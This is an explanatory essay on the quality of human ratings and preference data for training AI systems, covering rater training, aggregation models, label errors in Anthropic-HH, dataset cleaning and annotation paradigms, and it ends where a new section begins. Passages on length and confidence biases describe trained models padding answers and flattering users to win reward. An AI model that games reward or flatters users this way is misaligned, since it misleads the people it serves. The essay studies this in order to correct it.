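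Turnover can also change whether training saves money. Suppose the project pays each rater $10 for an hour of training. If one trained label replaces four untrained ones, it saves 30 cents, so a rater must supply 34 labels before the project recovers the $10. Mitra and colleagues point out that the cost of preparing workers shrinks per item as a dataset grows, but this holds only if the workers stay.

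A project can estimate its own bias and noise from a pilot with gold items. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend small pilots for a related reason, to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions or real differences of judgement. If the pilot reveals a constant bias, the project can subtract it and may not need the course. At $20 per expert answer, 25 gold items cost $500, a sixth as much as the course.

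### Raters per item

An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between having many people judge a few items and having a few people judge many. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research study that used real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar matters to simulate thousands of ways to spend a budget, with up to 500 raters per item. The simulator compared two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and recorded which allocations reliably detected the difference.

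The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and projects often needed more than ten. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the aim was to check a model against the majority's answer, but adding raters helped more when the aim was to match the whole range of people's opinions. With the right split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings could be enough.

Other research gives conflicting advice on how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible on a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

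Much of the conflict disappears once the purpose is clear. Suppose a project wants only a model's average score. If items' true scores have variance τ² and raters' noise has variance σ², then N items with K independent ratings each give an average with variance τ²/N + σ²/(NK). If the total number of ratings, NK, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest with one rating per item. If each item costs a to obtain and each rating costs c, the best number of ratings per item is √(aσ²/(cτ²)). With items at $2, ratings at 10 cents, and standard deviations of 12 points for noise and 20 points for true scores, that is 2.7. A project that needs to know how opinion divides on each item needs more than one rating per item, because a single rating can't show disagreement.

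These calculations assume that raters' errors are independent from one item to the next. In practice the same person rates many items and brings the same quirks to each, so collecting more ratings from the same few people doesn't average those quirks out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulation while tracking who gave each rating. On a set of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500 on most measures.

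Their results also complicate the advice about majority answers. For checking accuracy against the majority, one rating per item was best on the social media comments, as Korn and Welty would expect. But on conversations with a chatbot, 40 ratings per item were best, and the project needed 5,000 ratings.

In the comparisons behind these modest budgets, Pandita and colleagues made the worse model by altering 30% of its responses at random. On the chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference on some measures, with 100 people rating each of ten conversations. Ten conversations may be enough when a model's faults are spread evenly, but a real model that fails only on questions about medicine could pass such a test if none of the ten was about medicine.

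### Yes-or-no answers and finer scales

The form of the question affects how much clever aggregation can help. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict those of the other 19, and merged points on the scale to simulate coarser questions.

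One method took the share of workers who gave each answer and adjusted it towards the average pattern for all questions. The other was a small neural network that learned from earlier questions how each worker's answers related to everyone else's. With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 workers to match the simple method with 18. On a five-point scale it needed about ten, or 44% fewer, and on an 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer.

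The simple method estimates the share of people at or below each point on the scale by counting only whether each worker is above or below that point. The network can also use how far above or below the worker is. If a worker who is usually harsh gives a mildly negative score, most other people probably liked the proposal. A yes-or-no answer lacks that information, which may help explain why latent-truth models improve so little on a majority vote, since they mostly work with categories.

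The network predicted what a population would answer, correct or not, so its target would include any error that the whole population shares. It also had to learn from questions that both groups of workers had answered, which cost money. On measures closer to those that developers use for reward models, the saving with five points fell to about 29%. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a project with 10,000 questions, where the simple method uses 20 people per question, or 200,000 answers. The network needs 14 people per question plus 20 more on 1,000 training questions, or 160,000 answers, a saving of 20%. The training answers are a fixed cost, like a course for raters, and here the break-even point is about 3,300 questions. With 2,000 questions, the network would need 48,000 answers and the simple method 40,000.

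## Preference data for language models

Developers who collect preference data often have only one rater compare each pair of responses to a prompt. They can't take a majority vote on a pair, but they still combine the raters' judgements by fitting one reward model to all of them.

### Pooling comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B:

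P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing

ln L = Σ ln P(winner beats loser), summed over every comparison by every rater

This sum does not identify the rater. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write it in terms of a pooled win probability, which is the average of the raters' probabilities of preferring A. If that average is 70%, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The lead is the same whether every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70% of raters always choose A and the others always choose B. Fitting a reward model therefore averages raters' probabilities, giving more weight to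 people who supply more comparisons.

With only one comparison per pair, the model averages raters' judgments across pairs. It may be trained on thousands of pairs in which one answer ignores half the question, and it learns how raters respond to that on average. Careless clicks shrink the preferred answer's lead but don't reverse it, provided the clicks are random. If raters click at random a fifth of the time, an answer that careful raters would choose 90% of the time wins 82% of the time, and its lead in log-odds shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. For close pairs, the developer then needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same precision. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in a particular direction.

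The same arrangement makes it hard to judge any one rater. The Dawid–Skene model compares people who labelled the same items, but here each pair has only one rater. A developer can check a rater's choices against the reward model's predictions, but a surprising choice is weak evidence of carelessness when the two responses are close in quality. If 70% of careful raters would choose response A, then 30% would choose B, compared with 50% of random clickers. Choosing B therefore multiplies the odds that the rater is clicking at random by only about 1.7.

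Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many choices an inspector would have to examine to tell an attentive rater from one who guesses on some items. On three of four datasets, the inspector would need 100 to 500 choices per rater, even if they knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. That is 10 to 50 percent of a week's work for a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, so the company might as well have the inspector do the labelling.

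### How much of the data is wrong

Published error rates for preference data range from about 1% to nearly 50%, largely because researchers count different things as errors. Agreement between raters is the simplest measure. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time and err independently will agree on 68% of pairs. But two careful people with different tastes can also agree on 68% of pairs, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many choices were mistakes.

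In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked human choices against those of reward models. They had eight highly ranked reward models score both responses in each pair in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the eight agreed with the human choice for 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed for another 18.7%. By this standard, 26% of the dataset is doubtful, including 21% of the helpfulness pairs and 39% of the harmlessness pairs.

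Three people then re-examined 160 of the pairs, and could also call both responses good or both bad. Their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate. Some of the original choices were plainly wrong. For example, when the question was what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys. Among the pairs where all eight models and most of the three people opposed the original choice, 64% were clear mistakes of this kind. Even if that rate held for every pair where the models unanimously opposed the original choice, these mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Many of the other doubtful pairs, especially in the harmlessness half, had two bad responses, so a rater forced to choose could not give a right answer.

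Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report a much higher figure for the same dataset, which they call HH-RLHF. They used Cleanlab, which flags labels that a classifier confidently contradicts, and it flagged 39% of 321,600 samples. However, each sample was a single response with its prompt rather than a pair of responses. Whether a response wins also depends on the one it is compared with, so a poor response can win and a good one can lose. Even if raters always picked the better of two responses drawn at random, a perfect judge who saw only one of them and guessed "winner" whenever it was better than most would be wrong a quarter of the time.

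This problem probably accounts for much of the 39%. Cleanlab flagged 48% of the samples in SHP, the other dataset built from comparisons. In three datasets where people or language models had scored responses individually, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%.

### Whether a model can check the raters

When a reward model disagrees with a human rater, the model may be wrong. Suppose 10% of human choices are mistakes and a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, independently of the raters. Out of 1,000 choices, it will disagree with 80 of the 100 mistakes and 180 of the 900 correct choices. These disagreements make up 26% of the data, the same share as in Anthropic-HH, but the rater is right in 69% of them.

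A committee of models would do better if its members made different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Yeh and colleagues chose their committee from the RewardBench list.

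Reversing the flagged labels is a rough test of whether they were human errors, since the data should improve if most of them were. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, has labels from an AI model instead of people. They trained the same language model on each version of the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then scored each trained model's answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning (higher is better).

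| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o alone, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o alone, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs the committee rejected helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels did harm on three. The committee was evidently finding bad training examples, but many were not simple human errors. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague or empty prompts and some correct labels. They acknowledge that they cannot calculate how often the methods flag correct labels, because no answer key exists.

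The scores in the table also come from a reward model, which may share the committee's biases. Yeh and Li also measured how often GPT-4o judged the new model's answer at least as good as the old one's, which was 65% to 77% of the time for the committee with removal. Ties count as successes, though, so two equally good models that tied on 30% of prompts would also score 65%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues had more success with reversal. Their checks relied partly on labels that people had carefully verified, and reversing the pairs that failed them improved the reward model at every stage. A model seems better at detecting human errors when it has reliable human judgements to work from. Without them, it can still be used to flag pairs for rechecking. Yeh and colleagues propose that raters recheck a choice when every reward model contradicts it.

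### From a shared taste to the trained system

A check of this kind won't find a preference that raters and models share. One such preference is for longer answers, which look more helpful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common errors in preference data. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters choose one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's score for every extra 100 words. If raters would choose an answer only 35% of the time at equal length, 200 words of padding would raise that to 55%.

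More comparisons of the same kind measure this taste more precisely but don't remove it. The standard error of the 60% estimate is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.05 with a million.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies this preference. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward/β). Suppose the original model gives the short answer and the padded one equally often, and β is 0.1. The odds of padding become 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, so the trained model pads 98% of the time. This is the extremizing formula with an exponent of 10, applied to a preference that contains no information about quality. Real training may stop well before reaching the best policy, but it moves in this direction.

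Raters can also favor answers that sound confident or agree with them. A rater who can't check a claim may take assured wording as a sign of knowledge. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may prefer the reply that says yes, so flattery can sway ChatGPT users when they compare two replies to their own question. These preferences are harder to correct than a preference for length. A developer can compare answers of equal length, but confident answers are often confident because they are right, and users are often right too, so removing all credit for confidence or agreement would create a new bias.

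RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures how much style affects their choices. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer, and the test varies which is longer or more heavily formatted. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the correct answer.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
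| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters (2024) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, the 2024 model did worse than chance. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, still lost 26 points between the second and third columns. Many public comparisons come from language models, so these figures measure what reward models have learned but not how much of it they learned from people.

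The same researchers tested whether more data alone would help. They added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data, and the resulting reward model was no better on average across their benchmarks than the one they started with.

### Instructions, monitoring and pay

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured the effect of better instructions. The same raters checked three sets of public comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each checked set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks.

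| What the raters had | Gain in benchmark points |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI tools for checking facts and running code | 3.2 |

The three sets contained similar but different pairs, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, and the extra 0.7 from the guidelines is only slightly more convincing. The full protocol clearly helped, though this may be due more to the search engine, which let raters find out which answer was right, than to anything they learned.

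There is less evidence on recruitment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose, instruct and check their raters in very different ways, often without giving reasons. Two published datasets may therefore differ in recruitment, instructions and validation at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

To monitor raters, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest giving them some pairs twice. If an attentive rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will do so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of misclassifying either one. Comparing raters' choices with an expert's takes far more pairs when opinion is divided. If 70% of people, experts included, would choose the same response in every pair, the attentive rater agrees with the expert on 58.0% of pairs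 and the one who sometimes guesses on 56.4%, and telling them apart takes about 10,000 pairs. But repetition tests only consistency, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes tying raters' pay to their performance on gold items, which are questions with trusted answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues noted that quality is hard to assess in preference data because the data lack true labels. They compared two kinds of contract mathematically, measuring how far each falls short of what a company could achieve if it could see raters' effort directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, quadrupling the number of checked items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. If raters instead get a single bonus for passing a threshold, the shortfall drops only to a little under half.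 They did not test whether paying real raters this way produced better labels.

### Weighting users, dropping labels and choosing pairs

Cai and Li propose drawing the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other, because neither gold items nor repeated pairs suit comparisons made by a chatbot's users. If careful users prefer the stronger model 98% of the time, someone who nearly always pays attention will choose it in about 48 of 50 comparisons, while someone who pays attention a fifth of the time will choose it in about 30. An expectation-maximization procedure like Dawid and Skene's estimates each user's attentiveness, and the company drops the least attentive users.

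Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users, with a reward model standing in for a careful person. Dropping the fifth of users rated least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering gained nothing, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have gained 8 points. If the stronger model is also wordier, users who prefer short answers will look careless.

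Pan and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method compares each label with those of similar responses and leaves out the worst-fitting ones, in a share equal to the estimated share of errors. They reversed a fifth of the training labels in three datasets and tested the reward models on the original labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, from 0.120 to 0.107 and from 0.089 to 0.057. When they used the reward models to train two language models, the share of safe answers on three tests rose by 1 to 5 percentage points.

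This method finds randomly reversed labels most easily, because the labels of similar responses contradict them. Errors that come from a shared preference are harder to find. If raters usually prefer padded answers, a mistaken vote for padding agrees with the labels of similar responses, and the method may discard the rare correct vote for a short answer. Pan and colleagues concede that their assumption can fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

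A developer can also choose more informative pairs. The most useful pairs have close scores, because the rater's choice adds little when one response is almost certain to win. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated raters comparing 100 items with hidden true values. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, runs like a chess tournament and pairs items whose results so far make the outcome hardest to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed to outperform it.

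That saving probably won't fully carry over to preference data. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears 50 times, while a response in a preference dataset may appear only once. The simulated raters also had no bias. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a rater's slight preference for longer or more confident answers can decide the choice, so a dataset of close pairs could reflect such biases more than a dataset of random pairs.

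### Extending a small set of checked labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 combines careful raters with automatic labelling. Raters first verify a small set of comparisons under the full protocol. Several language models then label other pairs, with similar verified pairs in their prompts as examples, and the researchers combine the models' answers. They train a reward model on these labels, test it on the verified set, and in the next round collect more pairs like the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continues without people, keeping a new pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained solely on verified labels and passes at least one other automatic check.

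This process produced 26 million training pairs from 40 million public ones. The best resulting model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times as large. In a preliminary run, training on 290,000 of the curated pairs was enough to beat that earlier model. The human labels were essential. When language models curated the data without them, the score rose only 0.1 points above the starting model's, while adding verified examples to the prompts raised it by 0.9 points. Any taste the raters share could spread to millions of labels, so their protocol matters more than in an ordinary dataset.

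These experiments seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing both routes on the same preference data. They compare raters who have better tools with a panel of language models, but not with a larger group of ordinary raters, and they cover only one round of the process. A direct test would randomly assign raters to training or no training, have several people from each group judge the same pairs, and fit reward models to each group's choices, with and without weights for reliability. It would also need gold pairs in which the better answer is short, hesitant or unwelcome to the user, because an average score could improve while the raters' shared tastes stayed the same.

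## Disagreement where no single answer is right

Raters can disagree without anyone being mistaken, because they may hold different values or the question may have more than one reasonable reading. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences of this kind. Training raters and aggregating their judgments both tend to remove these differences along with the errors.

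Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot's replies are acceptable when a user has said something false. Six think the chatbot may politely change the subject, and four think it must correct the user. Each rater applies their own policy without error. In half of the replies, the chatbot changes the subject, so six raters accept them and four reject them. All ten agree on the other half.

A course teaching either the six raters' policy or its opposite would make the verdicts unanimous, so the agreement would not be evidence that one policy is better than the other. The labels would also no longer show how many people object.

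A latent-truth model that starts from the majority vote classifies the four raters as unreliable. They match the majority on only half of the replies, so a version that estimates one accuracy figure per rater gives them 50%, the same as random clicking, and ignores their votes. The full Dawid–Skene model classifies them as too strict and gives their rejections less weight.

A majority vote hides disagreement more as the panel grows. If raters are drawn at random from a population split 60 to 40, a panel of 101 will side with the larger group 98% of the time. A reward model does reflect a 60% preference by scoring the preferred answer only slightly higher, but reinforcement learning can then produce that kind of answer almost every time, as it does when raters prefer longer answers.

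### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a project should decide whether it wants raters' own views before it collects labels. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines define the right answer, and raters apply them even when they disagree. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views, and the dataset works like a survey.

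To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all judge whether the same 200 tweets were hateful. The table shows how often raters in each group agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Question and instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
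| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given only the short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Those given the definition had probably fallen back on their own views. Labels collected this way aren't the result of one consistently applied policy or a deliberate survey of opinion, and Röttger and colleagues think most subjective datasets have this problem.

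Prescriptive annotation suits oversight tasks with a settled standard, such as enforcing a platform's content policy or checking whether a model broke a specified safety rule. Disagreement then means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and both training raters and using latent-truth models are appropriate.

Descriptive annotation suits questions about the public, such as which replies users find offensive or whether they would accept a proposed policy. Training for it should teach people how to use the form, but not what to answer. Low agreement is no longer a sign of poor work, and it can take dozens or hundreds of raters to represent public opinion on one item.

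Strict guidelines can also produce agreement on something nobody meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who classified violence on television and pursued high agreement so intently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What majority labels leave out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels matched individual raters' labels. Of the 82 raters who marked which comments expressed disgust, 27 had a chance-corrected agreement with the majority below 0.3. Some of them may have been careless, but agreement also varied by race in a separate dataset on sentiment. It averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political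 affiliation were not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). Majority labels therefore fitted Black raters slightly worse on average, and fitted many individuals of both races much worse than either group's average.

Recruiting a more diverse pool does not solve the problem by itself, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues. Suppose a group makes up 20% of both the population and the rater pool, and all its members reject a reply that everyone else accepts. A random panel of five will include none of them 33% of the time. They will form a majority on only 6% of panels, so the group's view will rarely become the label under majority vote, even though recruitment was proportional.

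A single label can also hide that people would accept several answers. Malaysia's independence, for example, can reasonably date from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts about contested local matters. Three people judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked.

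For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three people. Keeping only the most accepted response would discard the others. For example, for a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it looks, because about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard if participants had accepted responses at random at their actual overall rate of 65%. A sounder finding is that participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. Standard preference data cannot record this because raters must pick a single winner.

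### Asking the same question twice

Other raters may have no real preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

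Their own evidence includes 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave identical chatbot replies scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these cases to the rater having no preference, as when one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, and another 32% to preferences that people construct on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Most of the rest looked like confusion about the task.

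These percentages don't show how common missing preferences are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified cases partly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to care, so greetings were bound to count as cases without a preference. Carelessness could also produce inconsistent scores, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content.

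Repeated judgements can separate settled disagreement from indecision. Suppose 60% of answers favour one policy. Perhaps 60% of raters always choose it and the others never do, or every rater chooses it 60% of the time. One round of judgements looks the same in both cases. In a second round, raters with settled views will all repeat their answers, while undecided raters will do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

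In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Workers changed their own label on 26% of items, while two different workers disagreed on 33%. By that comparison, about three quarters of the disagreement came from unstable answers and the rest from lasting differences between people.

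The researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, so ordinary items would probably produce steadier answers. The balance also differs between projects. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from raters' stable tendencies.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to identify why raters disagree. They proposed that items are subjective when each rater is consistent but raters disagree with each other, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled when raters are also inconsistent. Their experiment did not support this. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, though they found it hard to agree, and their categories had no significant relationship with either the raters' consistency or their agreement with each other.

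Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying questions as well as repeating them. A project can reword an item, reverse the order of two responses, or ask about different items that involve the same value. If a rater's answers change with the wording, the project should redesign the question or give those answers less weight. However, one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency test, so the project also has to find out how raters understand the word.

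### Asking for reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used raters' explanations to separate mistakes from defensible disagreements. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw everyone's labels and reasons, with names removed, and decided which made sense.

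One rater read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and labeled the claim that they can cost as much as $5 a contradiction. On seeing the item again, the rater rejected that label and agreed with a colleague that the text gives only the lowest price.

On 37.6% of the 500 items, at least one rater no longer stood by a label and reason they had given. Real variation remained even after the researchers removed every label that no rater who gave it still supported, with items averaging 1.5 labels, down from about 1.8. Some raters may have given up a defensible reading because other raters' reasons sounded better, so the method could overstate the errors. The items also came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed.

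Explanations take time to write, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a judgement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, therefore infer each rater's rules from their labels. They list features of each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and fit a simple set of rules that predicts which conversations the rater will call unsafe. They applied this to 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety ratings from 123 people, and found disagreements that call for different remedies:

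- Some raters marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. They had misunderstood the task and needed clearer instructions.
- Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not settle this, so its authors needed to revise it.
- When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually changed the subject, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters to accept it. If that reflects different values, clearer wording won't resolve it, and someone has to decide how to accommodate both views.

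Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and value differences overlap, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. The inferred rules are also only guesses about what people were thinking. The researchers tested the method on AI raters by editing out the features that, according to the rules, had led to a verdict. The rules predicted the new verdict for most but not all of the edited texts. A project could use such rules to decide which raters to interview.

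### Keeping more than one answer

The simplest alternative to a single label is to keep the whole distribution of raters' answers, so that a model learns to predict, for example, a 60–40 split. This also preserves raters' mistakes. If a fifth of raters click at random, 10% of people will appear to oppose a reply that every careful rater accepts.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a model that tries to remove the careless answers first. Like MACE, the model assumes that a rater either gives the true answer or spams, but it allows each group of raters to have its own true answer. In simulations with a 20% minority, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's answers as the share of divisive items rose. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of raters' reliability also correlated more strongly with the true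 values (0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE).

Accurate results for small groups require many more labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of raters, but it would have needed more than 15 to be as accurate for a group that made up 10%. Recruiting enough people from each group for every item is therefore more efficient than adding raters at random.

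The simulated groups were unanimous apart from spam, which matches the model's assumption but not how real groups behave. On real data, the method helped classifiers predict how groups would rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how individuals respond to particular items, which no demographic category would capture.

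Modelling individuals avoids that problem but seems to require a lot of data from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that gets around this by learning a few scoring functions that all raters share and representing each person as a weighted mixture of them. Earlier work found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

### Choosing the rule openly

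A project that keeps several views still needs a rule for choosing what the AI system does. Freedman proposes having a jury of individual reward models rank several candidate answers, then using a stated voting rule to pick one. People can then inspect the rule and argue about it. Standard RLHF also has a rule, but it is an unstated by-product of fitting one reward model. Freedman cites a proof that this rule is in effect the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a rater ranks it above another.

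Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If each first place earns two points, each second place one and each third place none, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins even though 60% of raters like A best. Every rater ranks C just below B, but including C changes the winner, because A would beat B by 60 to 40 without it.

Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, picks A with or without C. Freedman prefers it because language models tend to produce near-duplicate answers. One could also argue for B, since nobody ranks it last. No voting rule has every desirable property, and in Freedman's simulations the voting rule and the make-up of the jury both substantially affected the result.

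Sometimes no set of reward scores can represent the raters' choices. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This happens if equal numbers rank them A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

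A deployed system cannot both show a post and remove it, and as Röttger and colleagues point out, a social media company needs a model that applies the company's own policy. That is a good reason to settle on one policy, but not to let the majority decide each item. Suppose 40% of people object to a reply, and showing it does each of them twice as much harm as withholding it does each of the others. Withholding it is then the better choice because it does less total harm (0.6, against 0.4 × 2 = 0.8), but nobody could work this out if the project had kept only the majority's label.

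Oesterling and colleagues suggest flagging a reply if it is unsafe under any demographic group's rules. This protects minorities who want more caution, but it overrides people who want less, so it needs as much justification as a majority vote does.

A developer can also use both kinds of annotation, one after the other. The developer can first run a descriptive survey to learn how opinion divides, repeating some items to identify careless or undecided raters. Whoever is accountable for the system can then choose and publish a policy, which raters can learn to apply even if they disagree with it.

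## Tasks the raters cannot judge unaided

Raters can apply a policy only to outputs they can check. Some outputs are too long to read in the time available, some require knowledge the raters lack, and some are persuasive enough that most people accept a wrong answer. Training and aggregation both work less well on these. An hour's course can teach people what counts as a bug, but not how to program. Pooling helps if each rater understands a different part of the output, but not if everyone is guessing. It does even worse on persuasive outputs, because a vote amplifies any mistake that most raters make.

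### Wrong answers that convince

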